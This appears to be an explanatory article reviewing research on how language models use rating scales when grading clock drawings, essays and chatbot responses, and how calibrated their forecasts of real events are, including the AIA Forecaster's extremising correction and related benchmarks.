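GPT-5's scores were usually close to those of human scorers, but they often missed at both ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that human scorers had given a 0, and a 5 to only 22 of the 100 they had given a 5. Gemini gave a 5 to only three of those 100. Errors toward the centre of the scale made up 34.0 percent of GPT-5's scores, compared with 25.6 percent for the best image model. GPT-5's errors followed the same pattern on 386 drawings from Thailand.

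### Whether GPT-5 was avoiding the ends

Even a grader with no preference for middle scores would show some of this pattern, because any error on a 0 or a 5 has to move the score toward the middle. GPT-5 also made more errors of every kind. The 34.0 and 25.6 percent are shares of all 597 drawings, including those scored correctly. By calculation from the published error figures, GPT-5 gave the wrong score to roughly 57 percent of drawings and the image model to about 42 percent, so about 60 percent of each model's errors went toward the middle.

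Zhang and colleagues also compared how steeply each grader's average score rises with the human score. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower than the image model's, and the margin of error only just excludes zero. Over the whole scale, this difference makes GPT-5's range of average scores about a quarter of a point narrower.

Mistakes in the human scores also flatten the slope, especially where a score is rare. The researchers found only 97 zeros among some 12,700 test drawings. Suppose that 60 drawings deserve a 0 and 1,000 deserve a 1, and that human scorers wrongly mark 4 percent of the second group as 0. Then 40 of the 100 drawings labelled 0 deserve a 1. A perfect grader would give those 40 a 1, which would look like a bias toward the middle of the scale.

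Random mistakes can't be the whole explanation, since the image model was tested against the same labels and its errors were not concentrated in this way. The image model had learned where these scorers draw the line between 0 and 1 from thousands of their decisions, whereas GPT-5 had only the words "not recognizable as a clock" and may have given a 1 to anything with a trace of a clock in it.

GPT-5 could tell a 0 from a 1, but it probably couldn't tell a 4 from a 5 by the human scorers' standard. It applied a very strict standard for a 0, giving that score to about 34 of the drawings with a true score of 0 and only two of those with a true score of 1. At the top of the scale, it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings with a true score of 4 and 22 of those with a true score of 5. Zhang and colleagues take the 26 as proof that GPT-5 can use the top score but withholds it from drawings that deserve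 it. However, a grader that was merely reluctant to give a 5 would still give it more often to the better drawings, and GPT-5 didn't.

The researchers then changed the instructions to include 30 scored examples, five for each score. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 22 to 52 percent on drawings whose true score was five, but only from 35 to 41 percent on those whose true score was zero. The average error fell to 0.56. This improvement is consistent with GPT-5 having partly lacked the scorers' standard, though it still gave many drawings at both ends of the scale the wrong score.

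In another version, they removed the medical wording in case it was making GPT-5 cautious. Accuracy on true fives fell to 5 percent, which is evidence against that idea. But they also removed the reference to the study's scoring criteria and told GPT-5 to judge how accurately the drawing showed a clock at 11:10, a time the original prompt did not mention. GPT-5 may have become stricter about the position of the hands. Accuracy on zeros hardly changed, at 37 percent, so a stronger tendency to choose middle scores is a poor explanation for the drop on fives.

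Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn human raters' aversion to extreme ratings during preference training. They did not test a model from before that training, so this remains a guess.

### Harsh graders and generous ones

Studies of essay grading also find compression, along with a general harshness that is often the bigger problem. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Overall, the models averaged about 88 points below the human scorers. On average, they gave the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points more than the humans did, and the strongest fifth 216 points fewer. Without the overall harshness, the models would score the weakest fifth about 150 points above the humans and the strongest fifth about 128 points below, which looks like strong compression.

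Chance variation in the human scores could explain much of this. An essay that a scorer happened to mark generously is more likely to land in the top fifth, and any second grader will tend to mark it lower. Sunkavalli therefore used four sets of English essays with two human scores per essay, sorted the essays by the first score and compared the models' scores with the second. Compression was clear in two sets and absent in the third. In the fourth, the models' scores were more spread out than the human scorer's.

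The 12 models differed in harshness, scoring from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. Their correlations with the human scores were all similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a grader by correlation alone would not notice the differences in harshness.

Newer models are harsh too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 258 essays by learners of English, each scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. They also tested Jev and Decider, two models built to choose among fixed answers. Human scorers gave a 4 or 5 in 36 percent of cases, but Jev and the three language models did so in at most about 4 percent. Luna gave a 1 in 376 of 1,548 cases, although the human label was a 1 only once, so Luna was not avoiding both ends of the scale.

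Adding one point to every score raised the share of exact matches with the human label from 14 to 47 percent for Luna and from 30 to 60 percent for Gemini. Human scorers matched each other about 51 percent of the time. But adding a constant does not correct compression. When the human label rose by one point, the scores from Jev and the language models rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points. The same figure for one human scorer against another is 0.50, which is below 1 because the scorers disagree. The models' figures should have been above 0.50, since Rao and Callison-Burch compared them with an average of two scorers, which is less noisy than one.

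Decider was an exception. One version matched the human labels 51 percent of the time with no correction, so a machine grader need not be harsh or compress its scores. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human scorers judged each essay against other learners' work, while most of the models applied the description of a 5, "native-like facility", literally. GPT-5 may have applied "accurate depiction of the clock task" literally too.

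When models grade chatbot responses, the scores often bunch near the top. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that GPT-4o and Mistral Small tended to give a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, while DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), Qwen3 models gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems close to 10 out of 10, but GPT-OSS models used most of the scale on the same solutions. Bunching is common, but where the scores bunch depends on the model and the task, and is often far from the middle of the scale.

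The instructions can also shift a model's scores. When Li and colleagues included a sample answer with a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give similar scores to the answers they graded next. A sample answer with a score of 5 did not have this effect and gave the best agreement with human scores. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the range of the scale also shifted the scores, though stronger models were generally less affected.

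### Ties between different answers

A grader that uses only a few of the available scores produces many ties, even on a fine scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 requests on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67 percent of the pairs of responses to the same request tied. The dataset's reference scores tied only 16 percent of the time.

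Landesberg then used the scores to pick the best of the four responses, breaking ties at random. The picks achieved 21 percent of the possible improvement over choosing at random. In a smaller test of five other models, the figure ranged from 19 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 69 percent for GPT-5.2.

GPT-5 could often tell which of two responses was better even when it had given them the same score. Landesberg showed it 7,000 pairs of responses side by side and asked which was better, allowing ties. Ties fell from 60 percent with separate scoring to 4 percent, and the improvement over random choice rose from 21 to 61 percent of the maximum. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5's separate scores had tied although the reference scores differed. When it compared these responses directly, it almost always picked one, and it was right 79 percent of the time. But in a stricter test with four responses and a fixed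 budget, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring.

Other models call many ties even when they compare answers directly. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared passages of differing relevance to a search query and called a tie in about 24 to 45 percent of cases, more often when the passages were closer in quality. When they picked a winner, they were right more than 85 percent of the time. These ties look like missed differences, but a tie is correct when two answers have the same content. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) counts the two kinds of tie separately, because a change that makes a grader less biased can also make it miss real differences in quality.

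### Averaging over the possible scores

A language model's written score leaves out some of the information in its token probabilities. Suppose a model grading one response gives a probability of 60 percent to "4" and 40 percent to "5". For a second response, it gives 60 percent to "4" and 40 percent to "3". The most likely written score is 4 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.4 for the first response and 3.6 for the second.

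*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this average with the most likely score in 120 combinations of model, test and method, and the average agreed better with the preferred answers in 92. On one standard test with a scale of 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17 percent of pairs of responses and Llama 3.1 8B's in 35 percent. The right response had the higher average in about 70 percent of those ties. A later study of several graders, *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), also found that averaging usually helps.

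The method works less well when a model reasons before it gives a score, because the model then usually puts nearly all the probability on one score. In Wang and colleagues' test, the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities was less than half as wide when it wrote an explanation first.

Averaging also does not prevent compression and can add to it, because doubt about a top score lowers the average, as in Douven's account of human raters. The method recovers the order of the responses, which is enough to choose between them but not to decide whether an essay passes.

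Graders can avoid choosing a number. *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) has a person or a model write down what a response lacks, then calculates a rating from how similar that text is to the response. This produces fewer ties than whole-number ratings. But a random number would also break ties, so the ratings are better only if they also put the responses in the right order.

### Training on machine grades

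Developers use model grades in place of human labels in two main ways. In the first, a model grades several responses to each request, and the developer pairs a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one to make preference data. If training uses only the order of the two scores, compressing them toward the middle of the scale does no harm unless the grader also rounds. For example, if a grader moves every score halfway toward 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 and then rounds to a whole number, a response that deserves a 5 gets a 4, and one that deserves a 4 gets 3.5, which rounds to 4, so the two responses tie.

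*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset built from GPT-4's scores, the "chosen" and "rejected" responses often had identical scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found frequent ties when other models rated a set of 273,000 pairs, because the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. A developer who drops tied pairs loses many of the close comparisons, but keeping them and picking winners arbitrarily adds random labels to the data, which shrinks the score gaps that a reward model learns.

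In the second use, the grade itself serves as the reward. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several responses to the same request, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This cancels out compression that shrinks all the gaps between grades by the same proportion. For example, grades of 90, 70, 60 and 60 have the same effect on training as their compressed versions, 74, 62, 56 and 56.

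If every response gets a 4, the grades give training no direction. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a similar result for a reward that combines a grade with whether a solution works. If all attempts at a problem get the same grade, the reward ranks them only by their chance of working. Dividing by the spread of the grades can also magnify a stray grade. If seven responses get a 4 and one gets a 5 by luck, the lucky one is reinforced as strongly as if it had scored 40 points above the others on a 100-point scale. If a grader can't tell a 4 from a 5, as GPT-5 apparently couldn't with the clocks, its grades don't reward a model for improving once the model's responses deserve a 4.

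Landesberg argues that weak ranking within each request would make training slower or noisier, but measured only the choice of responses. The closest practical test is in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), where a model repeatedly tried to copy a table and another model scored the attempts. Between 24 and 42 percent of pairs got the same score even when one copy was clearly more accurate. Picking the highest-scoring of eight attempts was no better than picking one at random, but with only 40 tables, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

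Human-scored examples can help correct a grader that scores too high or too low overall. With 100 of them, Sunkavalli reduced the typical error on the Brazilian essays from 191 points to 160 by adding a constant to the scores, and to 154 by also stretching the scale. But stretching can't separate responses that have the same score. When Landesberg recalibrated several models' scores without changing their order, the correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23 percent, but the choice of responses did not improve.

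Using several language models as graders helps less than using several people, whose careless mistakes tend to differ. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on the errors Jev made most confidently, the three language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. Taking the typical verdict of several graders was never clearly more accurate than using the best single grader.

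Changing the grader's version can also corrupt a dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. If a developer switched from 4.5 to 4.6 partway through grading and compared responses from before and after the switch, the ones graded by 4.5 would tend to score higher regardless of their quality.

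## Language models' forecasts of real events

The strongest claim that language models hedge comes from research on forecasting. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) write that language models "hedge too much and are too cautious", often giving 60 percent to an event whose true chance is about 85 percent. The forecasting system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater became more accurate when they applied a formula that moves every forecast away from 50 percent. The improvement has other possible explanations, though, and most tests of other models find forecasts that are about right or too extreme.

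### How the AIA Forecaster works

The system runs on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each question, ten copies of the model search the news separately, and each writes an explanation and a probability. Another copy, the supervisor, reads the ten explanations, lists the points where they disagree and searches for facts that would settle them, such as how often similar events have happened. The supervisor's revised forecast replaces the average of the ten probabilities only if the supervisor rates its confidence in the revision as high.

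The last step applies this correction to the forecast *p*:

corrected forecast = *p*^α / (*p*^α + (1 − *p*)^α)

The formula extremises forecasts, moving them away from 50 percent, if α is above 1, and moves them toward 50 percent if α is below 1. It is a simple form of Platt scaling, a standard way to recalibrate a model's probabilities. Alur and colleagues fixed α at √3, or about 1.73, to avoid tuning the system to its test questions. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had proposed that value in 2022 for combining several forecasts.

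A forecast of 60 percent means odds of 1.5 to 1. Raising 1.5 to the power of 1.73 gives odds of about 2 to 1, or 67 percent. The forecast nearer the true chance has the better expected Brier score, so 67 percent is expected to score better than 60 percent only if the true chance is above their midpoint, about 63 percent.

| Original forecast | Corrected forecast | The correction helps if the true chance is above |
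|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 63% |
| 70% | 81% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% |

The main test used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark. For comparison, the table includes the general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run of the model | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
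| With the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| After the correction | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 |
| General public (median) | 0.1451 |

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the correction. In one passage, 0.1076 is the score of the corrected ten-run average, but in the headline results it is the score of the whole system, including the supervisor. The correction therefore improved the score by either 0.0064 or 0.0049, roughly 4 to 6 percent. It also helped when the researchers fitted it to an older set of questions and then applied it to the current ones, although the score was worse, at 0.1104.

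### Why the correction might help without any hedging

Averaging can pull forecasts toward the middle even if no single forecast is hedged. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 70 percent. Both say 70 percent, so the average is 70 percent, but someone who had both pieces of evidence should say about 84 percent.

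Random error has a similar effect. Suppose the evidence supports 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. One run of a model overstates the odds by a factor of six and gives 98 percent, and another understates them by the same factor and gives 60 percent. Their average is only 79 percent, because there is more room for error below 90 than above it. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives 90 percent. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that this kind of average did slightly better than an ordinary one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

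Ten runs of one model probably share more evidence and more mistakes than ten people do, which would make both effects smaller. The cleanest test would correct single runs, where there is no averaging to undo, but *AIA Forecaster* compares corrections applied to the ten-run average.

The superforecasters' results also suggest that averaging matters. Their forecasts, which combined about eight answers per question, improved most with an α of 1.72, almost exactly the value that Alur and colleagues used for their system. These forecasts came from people, so the need for a correction of this size isn't peculiar to language models or their training with reinforcement learning.

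The best α for the system was higher, at 2.27, which turns a forecast of 60 percent into 72 percent rather than 67. The difference might reflect some extra caution in the model. But fitting the correction to the benchmark itself only improved the score from 0.1076 to 0.1071. If the score is this insensitive to α, we can't estimate the best value very precisely from 498 questions.

Another study of o3 found little sign of hedging. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models news summaries and 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and averaged five forecasts per question. The models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. Qwen3-32B, for example, gave near-certain probabilities to events that happened about half the time. The forecasts from o3 and o3-pro were better calibrated. Lu's questions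 and news search differed from Bridgewater's, so o3 could still have hedged in the AIA Forecaster, but it evidently doesn't hedge everywhere.

The AIA Forecaster could be badly overconfident when it lacked news. In a test on 64 live prediction markets, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Forecasts between 40 and 60 percent can't score worse than 0.36, even if all of them are on the wrong side of 50, so the version without search must have made some confident mistakes.

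### Two published examples of hedging

Alur and colleagues give two of o3's explanations as examples of hedging. In one, the model estimated the chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. It cited the index's rise in about 61 percent of past months, discussed interest rates and other risks, and lowered its initial estimate from 62 percent to 60. An answer near the historical rate was reasonable unless the model had left out strong evidence, so the fact that the index did rise doesn't make 60 a hedged forecast.

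The other explanation is a better example of hedging. The question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model put the chance that the record would survive a random week at over 99 percent, then mentioned the upcoming races in Paris and a possible problem with Wikipedia's updates. It wrote that the forecast should go from 98 to 97 percent "to hedge" these risks. The change worsened its Brier score by only 0.0005, and the record was more likely to fall during the Olympics than in a random month.

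Both events happened, so any forecast below 100 percent looks too cautious in hindsight. Showing hedging would require a large group of events forecast at about 60 percent, of which far more than 60 percent happened.

The researchers think preference training probably caused the hedging, but they didn't compare models before and after it. In the earlier evidence on factual questions, this kind of training seemed mostly to make models more confident.

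### Training on real outcomes

A developer can also train a model on how events turned out, without any human preferences. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, using a fairly small model and 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. They rewarded each forecast with its negative Brier score, which should encourage honest probabilities.

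The researchers first trained the model with GRPO, which divides the differences in reward within a group of responses by their standard deviation. On a scale of 0 to 100, 39.3 percent of the trained model's forecasts were from 0 to 10 or from 90 to 100, and many were exactly 0 or 100. For a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, its response described this as extremely unlikely and gave a forecast of 0. When the researchers removed the division, the share of forecasts in those two ranges fell to 7.9 percent.

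In a simplified example, an event has a true chance of 90 percent and the model makes two forecasts, 90 and 100 percent. The forecast of 100 scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so the forecast of 90 scores about 0.01 better on average. But with only two forecasts in the group, dividing by the standard deviation makes every difference in score the same size. The forecast of 100 scores better nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model toward 100. The researchers compared four forecasts at a time, but the division still shrinks the rare large penalties that should discourage overconfidence.

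A third version added 100,000 automatically generated questions and penalties for nonsensical text. That model put 13.1 percent of its forecasts in the lowest and highest tenths of the probability scale.

These percentages don't show which model was too bold or too timid, because the right share depends on how many events were nearly certain. After training on the larger set of questions without the division, the model's Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.192, and the average gap between its forecasts and the actual frequencies fell from 0.089 to 0.054. The model was still much less accurate than Polymarket's prices, which scored 0.151.

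### Prompts that move forecasts

The wording of the prompt also changes how far forecasts are from 50 percent, but rarely makes them more accurate. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two Claude 3.5 models, using 100 questions from ForecastBench. For all four models, the most common and median forecasts were close to 50 percent.

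Many of those forecasts were probably sensible. The models had no access to current news, and some of the questions were close to coin flips, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature a week later. Forecasts were closest to 50% on questions drawn from economic and financial data, many of which were about whether a number would go up.

The published averages allow a rough check for hedging, because hedged forecasts get better Brier scores than their own probabilities imply, and overconfident ones get worse scores. For example, forecasts of 60 percent average 0.24 if the forecaster is calibrated, but a better 0.22 if the events actually happen 70 percent of the time. Across the 38 prompts, a calibrated forecaster whose forecasts were spread as widely around 50 percent as the models' were would have scored about 0.208. The four models averaged about 0.216, which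 is slightly worse and so doesn't suggest hedging, though with only 100 questions the difference could easily be chance.

One prompt warned the models against favouring round numbers. The table compares it with some of the others. A positive change in the Brier score means the forecasts got worse, and an asterisk marks a change that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts.

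| Added instruction | Average distance from 50 | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 points | – |
| Avoid a bias toward round numbers | 14.1 points | +0.011 |
| Be careful of overconfidence | 13.7 points | 0.000 |
| Start from how often similar events happen | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | 17.5 points | +0.033* |
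| Use Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.030* |

The warning about round numbers did not improve the forecasts. The study measured accuracy and distance from 50 but not the share of round answers, so the models may have ignored the warning or given less round numbers that were no more accurate. Two of the prompts that moved forecasts furthest from 50 made them clearly worse, which suggests that hedging was not the main problem. This is only indirect evidence about extremising, because a prompt, unlike the formula in the AIA Forecaster, can also change which side of 50 a forecast falls on.

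Lu did find strong compression with one unusual prompt, which asked the models to write a script, set on the day the outcome was known, in which two famous forecasters discuss it. With this prompt, two Claude Sonnet models gave probabilities of about 50 percent to events that happened about 80 percent of the time. The newer model had a worse Brier score when writing the script than when asked directly (0.2345 versus 0.1810). So the same model can be overconfident with one prompt and far too cautious with another.

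### Moving too little on new evidence

A forecaster can also be too cautious about changing a forecast. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave six small models questions from Metaculus, first alone and then with a relevant news item. They compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the average human forecast on the site. Across 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, the models changed their forecasts too little. They also report that the models often fell back on conservative or generic values.

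The scale may partly explain this. The models gave probabilities from 1 to 10, with 5 labelled as a "50-50 chance", while the human forecasts could change by a single percentage point. A model that should move from 60 to 63 percent could only stay at 6 or jump to 7, and the researchers counted even tiny human changes when they checked whether a model had moved in the right direction. The largest of the six models had about 8 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about leading systems.

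The models matched the human direction more often when the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The best model matched it 49 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when the researchers worked out the direction from its two stated probabilities. So the model sometimes identified the direction the news implied but gave probabilities that didn't reflect it.

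### Consistency checks and the forecaster who always says 50

Researchers can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. In the meantime, they can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. For example, the probability that a party wins an election and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 100 percent. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models' forecasts against ten such rules. One of their measures of inconsistency is the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

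A forecaster who always says 50% would pass seven of the ten rules in these tests. Paleka and colleagues name three of the seven, and the other four come from applying the remaining rules in the same way. The table lists six of the ten rules and shows how strongly breaking each one correlates with a worse Brier score. The researchers used one set of questions from forecasting sites and another that they generated from news articles.

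| Rule | Always saying 50 | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same forecast | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | Fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | Fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
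| P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A, B and C) | Fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The two rules with the strongest correlations on both sets of questions are among the three that the uninformative forecaster fails. For example, it gives a 50 percent chance to A, to B, and to B if A happens, so it should give a 25 percent chance to both happening, but it says 50. A developer who wants to catch uninformative answers should therefore use rules like these. The rule about opposites is the easiest to explain, but a forecaster that always says 50 percent never breaks it. OpenAI's o1-mini broke it by a meaningful margin in more than half of cases, so the uninformative forecaster would have looked much better than o1-mini on this rule.

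Consistency is also a poor target for training. Adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules made them more consistent by those rules but not reliably more accurate.

### Whether forecasts in 2026 still need extremising

Three relevant studies from 2026 give no good evidence that newer models would gain from extremising. In the most direct of these, Murphy built a system that searches the web, keeps a running summary of the evidence and averages five forecasts. On 400 questions from ForecastBench, Platt scaling did not clearly improve the forecasts from Gemini 3.1 Pro overall. Another method, which could only pull forecasts toward 50%, worked best when it left them unchanged.

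In preliminary tests with a different model, Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling did help a little. It improved results on a 100-point version of the Brier score by 0.72 points when the model was given market prices and by 1.48 points when it wasn't. The larger gain would turn an ordinary Brier score of 0.16 into about 0.148. But Platt scaling can make forecasts either more or less extreme, so a gain from it alone isn't a sign of hedging.

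Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, found that models' forecasts were too high on questions where only about 30 percent of the events happened. Their system therefore moves every forecast above 30 percent halfway down to 30, and every forecast below 30 a fifth of the way up to it. An average forecast of 80 percent becomes 55, whereas the correction in Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster would raise it to 92.

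This corrects a tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes". It isn't simply the opposite of extremising, because it changes a forecast of 40 to 35, which is further from 50. The researchers chose its numbers using the same 250 questions on which they first tested the system, but applied them unchanged to 231 others. On those 231, the whole system beat its strongest rival by 18 percent on the Brier score, though the correction was only one part of the system.

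The third study, *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compares two ways of turning the same evidence into a forecast. In the usual method, a model reads all the evidence at once and writes a probability. In the new method, the model judges each piece of evidence separately, and a formula combines those judgments with a starting estimate. The study tested five recent models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On a subset of the tasks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.184 with the usual method and 0.088 with the new one. A measure of overconfidence fell from 0.317 to 0.150.

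The new method was less overconfident than the usual one, by 13 points for events a week ahead and by 23 points for events two months ahead. Models using the usual method kept committing to one outcome even when the evidence was more indirect, which is the opposite of hedging. The benchmark also included tasks about finding information, so the overall figures don't describe forecasting alone.

### Exact 50s and missing answers

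No study seems to have counted how often 2026 models forecast exactly 50 percent. Such a count would need to separate real forecasts of 50 from missing ones. In an early version of Murphy's experiment, Kimi K2.5 submitted a forecast in only 6.2 percent of attempts at market questions when it had no running summary, and the software recorded the failures as 50. Most of the recorded forecasts were therefore 50s, nearly all of them entered by the software. Turtel and colleagues also scored missing forecasts as 50. PRISM similarly contains 50s from sliders that were left untouched.

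Software can also limit extreme forecasts. Murphy's system raises any submitted forecast below 2 percent to 2 percent and lowers any above 98 percent to 98 percent. This protects against disastrous errors, but someone who saw only the final numbers would think the model was being cautious.

### How accurate the best systems are

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were probably about as accurate as superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimated how well they would have done on newer questions. It warns that this estimate gets less reliable over time.

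The critique *The copier line* points out that forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market price for questions taken from prediction markets. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. A model that copied the price would look accurate and well calibrated without using its own judgment. When Alur and colleagues gave their system the market price, its Brier score on 76 market questions improved from 0.085 to 0.075.

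Metaculus runs contests between professional forecasters and automated systems, or bots. Its *FutureEval spring results* cover 173 bots and 297 questions from early 2026, and the professionals did better than the bots. Seven of the ten best bot makers were hobbyists. Eleven bots ran the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools, and the differences between their scores could have been due to chance.

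Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in the summer of 2026 that a bot had come third in the latest cup, behind two people. Luck matters a lot in a single contest, and the article concluded that humans and AI systems were about level.

Systems that score this well can't be giving many uninformative 50s. If a system with a Brier score of 0.11 replaced a random tenth of its forecasts with 50, its score would rise by about 0.014. That is about two-fifths of the gap between superforecasters' and the general public's scores on the questions used to test the AIA Forecaster.

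The results are less informative about compression, because a team can extremise its model's forecasts before submitting them. But a system can do well without extremising. In an earlier series of contests, Metaculus entered simple bots that searched the internet once, made five forecasts with the same prompt and submitted a combination of them. The bots that used the newest models finished in the top six in four consecutive quarters.
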